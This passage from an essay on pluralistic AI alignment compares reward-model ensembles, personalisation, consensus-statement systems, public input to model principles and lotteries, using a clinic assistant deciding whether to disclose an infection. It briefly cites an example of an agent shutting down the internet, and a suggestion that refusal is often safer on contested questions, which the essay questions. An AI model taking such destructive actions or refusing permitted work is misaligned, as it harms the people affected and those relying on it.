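where *p*(*y*, *z*) is the share of people who prefer answer *y* to answer *z*, and *p̂*(*y*, *z*) is the total weight of the reward models that do.

For the clinic, three reward models weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, each scoring answers by one of the patients' rankings, would match all three majorities exactly. A single reward model can't, because it always scores the same answer in a pair higher.

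In practice, nobody knows the rankings, so Halpern and colleagues train the first reward model on the observed vote shares, train the next on the errors that remain, readjust all the weights, and repeat. They prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε, however many annotators there are. In tests on four sets of comparisons, using a small Llama model, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best score any single reward model could achieve, and adding more than about six hardly helped.

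An ensemble can match how patients split on every pair of acts without matching their full rankings. Suppose half the patients rank the acts Tell, Press, Silent and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them Press, Tell, Silent and the other half Silent, Tell, Press. Nobody in the first population ranks Press first, while half of the second does, but an ensemble trained only on pairs can't distinguish the two populations.

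Halpern and colleagues also worry that an ensemble might include a reward model with extreme views. They show that designers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with only a limited loss of calibration. But this filter measures distance from other people's opinions, so it could remove a principled minority as easily as a dangerous one.

A good match for a whole population can also hide bad matches for the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size favour an option, and a model swaps the two figures. Its overall figure of 50 per cent is still correct. If the two groups were patients and partners, the clinic could report perfect calibration while the assistant misrepresented both.

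### Following the user's view

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, in which the model follows one user's values. One common method is to train a reward model that adapts to each user's choices. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from pluralism, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people.

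Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model can respond to a chosen viewpoint without representing it accurately. Suppose a religious group splits 60 to 40 in favour of telling partners, and the model's default is 50 to 50. When a user asks for that group's view, the model shifts to 95 to 5. The shift is in the right direction, but the model goes from 10 points off to 35 points off. They therefore recommend measuring whether steering brings the model closer to the group's real answers, and including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way, where a faithful model should barely move.

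Personalisation can also reduce the range of views a user sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the separate claims people make in online discussions. It finds that the models cover fewer of those claims once the user reveals a belief.

A more serious problem is that the answer may affect people other than the user. A patient who wants to keep the secret can pick a strict duty-based view, and the assistant will then give the answer the patient wants, in the terms the patient prefers. Because the partner never gets to pick a view, a designer who honours each user's values in effect gives the partner no weight.

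Defenders reply that personalisation should have limits. Users could choose the assistant's tone, or the moral tradition in which it discusses their own diet, but not whether it warns someone else. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because a choice among a few widely held views carries less risk of an echo chamber than a model built for each person. This answer is sensible, but somebody must still set one common limit for people who disagree about what it should be, and that requires an aggregation rule.

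### A statement that most people can accept

The best-known system for writing consensus statements is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze rule, a Condorcet method, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members vote on a few such winners, criticise the one they choose, and vote on revised versions.

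The designers used rankings to avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences and to discourage exaggeration. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that people in the 2024 experiments preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators a little over 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards. After the round of criticism, minority opinions had a disproportionately large influence on the statement.

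In a later paper, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze voting rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else, and that the experiments showed minority influence only on average. They prefer the proportional veto core, which protects groups of every size. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if more than 70 per cent of the alternatives are ones that every member likes better. In general, for a group with a share *s* of the voters, the threshold is 1 − *s* of the alternatives. A simple procedure finds a statement that, with high probability, comes close to meeting this standard. It collects a large number of statements, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and deletes the remaining statement that voter likes least, until one is left.

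The veto core resolves the cycle in the clinic's second profile. A group that ranks one of the three acts last prefers the other two thirds of the acts to it, so the group can block that act if it has more than a third of the voters. The 40 per cent who rank Silent last can block Silent, and the 35 per cent who rank Press last can block Press. The 25 per cent who rank Tell last are too few to block it, so Tell wins.

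Near-copies of an option can still change the result. If the software adds Late Silence and counts all four acts equally, the 60 per cent who prefer both kinds of silence to telling can block Tell, and only Silent remains. Splitting Silent's original third of the weight between the two silences, in any proportion, makes Tell win again, although the same remedy failed for the Borda rule. Someone still has to recognise that the two silences are versions of one option. Chooi and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how much weight each alternative gets, and say that voters need to find those weights broadly acceptable.

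One study compared several rules on six political topics. Each test had 100 simulated voters and 100 statements, but each rule was given only 20 of each. A veto-based rule nearly always chose a statement that no group could block. The Borda rule came second, followed by the Schulze rule, and choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings did worse than choosing at random. However, a language model simulated all the voters, and the jury experiments suggest that models reproduce the variety of human opinion poorly.

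*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes another objection, by the critic Volpe, that optimising for agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, which should leave people free to remain unconvinced. Tessler and colleagues worry that the system could produce short, bland statements in much larger groups. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, although they weren't shown any AI-written statements.

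*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, an online platform that groups participants by their votes and shows where the groups disagree. For the clinic, that display might be more useful than a consensus statement. Nearly everyone could accept a statement that patients should get a fair chance to tell their partners first, but it would not help when the patient refuses, which is the case the assistant faced.

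### Public input into a model's principles

Developers also guide their models with written principles. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project by Huang and colleagues, took its principles from members of the public. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested whether that method made a model represent more viewpoints.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later attempt, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The biggest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes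 these disagreements suggested and set others aside after internal review.

The 80 per cent is hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model's agreement with people may come partly from that training and not from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model could read the same Spec differently and produce different proposals. The company also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final changes. It concentrated on preferences that the group shared, so people who disagreed with the rest had little effect on a process meant to include them.

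Even principles that everyone endorses can leave a decision unsettled. Suppose every patient and partner endorses two rules for the clinic, "keep patients' confidences" and "protect people from serious harm". These rules don't settle whether the assistant should tell a patient's partner about the infection. The model that applies them will disclose it only if it counts the infection as serious harm. Halpern and colleagues observe in their 2026 survey of preference training that written principles are a product of aggregation and that someone must still use discretion when they conflict. The interpreter's judgment therefore becomes the aggregation rule, and it is harder to inspect than a formula.

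OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence won't settle which trade-offs to make. It compares the Spec to a constitution, which also needs rulings on particular cases.

OpenAI resolves conflicts mainly by ranking authorities. Developers and users can't override a small set of hard rules at the top, but they can change the defaults below them. OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale.

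This turns a conflict of values into a conflict of authority, which is much easier to settle. It resembles Kolker and colleagues' ranking of theories, but ranks the people who give instructions instead. The partner gives the assistant no instructions, so only the rules can protect them. OpenAI's hard rules cover behaviour that could contribute to direct physical harm, but whether keeping a patient's secret contributes to such harm is again a matter of interpretation. For grey areas, OpenAI lists considerations in the Spec, such as avoiding irreversible actions and finishing the task quickly, but deliberately gives no mechanical rule for balancing them.

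### When the assistant has to act

Pluralistic systems avoid Arrow's theorem as long as they only describe opinion, because the theorem applies to rules that produce a single ranking and these systems produce a list of views. A perfectly calibrated ensemble meets close equivalents of most of Arrow's conditions. It accepts any set of rankings. The percentage it gives for Tell over Press depends only on how people compare those two acts, it reaches 100 if everyone prefers Tell, and no one person determines it. The only condition the ensemble fails is that the output be a ranking, and its percentages still contain the patients' cycle.

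But a set of percentages is not an action the assistant can take. If it follows the majority on each pair of options, it runs into the same cycle again. If it lists the three options and waits, the partner remains uninformed, so the assistant has chosen Silent for now.

Defenders can reply that the assistant should present the options to a doctor and let the doctor decide. That is probably right for a decision this serious, because the doctor is accountable, can ask questions, and will choose better after seeing the disagreement than after seeing a false consensus. But the doctor then has to combine the views, and an agent that must act within seconds can't wait for a person to decide.

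The ensemble could also pick one of its reward models at random, in proportion to the weights, and choose the option that model scores highest. This is a random dictatorship, so the earlier objection to lotteries applies. With the clinic's weights, two patients in the same situation would receive different treatment about 66 per cent of the time.

Repeated draws make this worse, as Ecoffet and Lehman showed with their example of an agent shutting down the internet. Disclosure is irreversible, so each new draw raises the chance that the assistant will have told the partner. If it draws again in each of five conversations with the same patient, that chance reaches 92 per cent, although only 40 per cent of patients ranked disclosure first.

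The best general defence of a lottery is that it treats patients equally before the draw, because each faces the same odds, and gives smaller groups some influence. The assistant could also draw once per patient and keep to the result, which stops the odds from building up over repeated draws. Identical patients would still be treated differently. A single draw for the whole clinic would treat them alike, but one view chosen by chance would then apply to everyone.

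Halpern and colleagues suggest a narrower role for random choice. They recommend it especially for creative work, such as stories, images and recommendations, where variety is welcome and nobody is entitled to the same result as anyone else. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they say, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. That is reasonable advice for a chatbot, but in the clinic, refusing to decide would again leave the partner uninformed.
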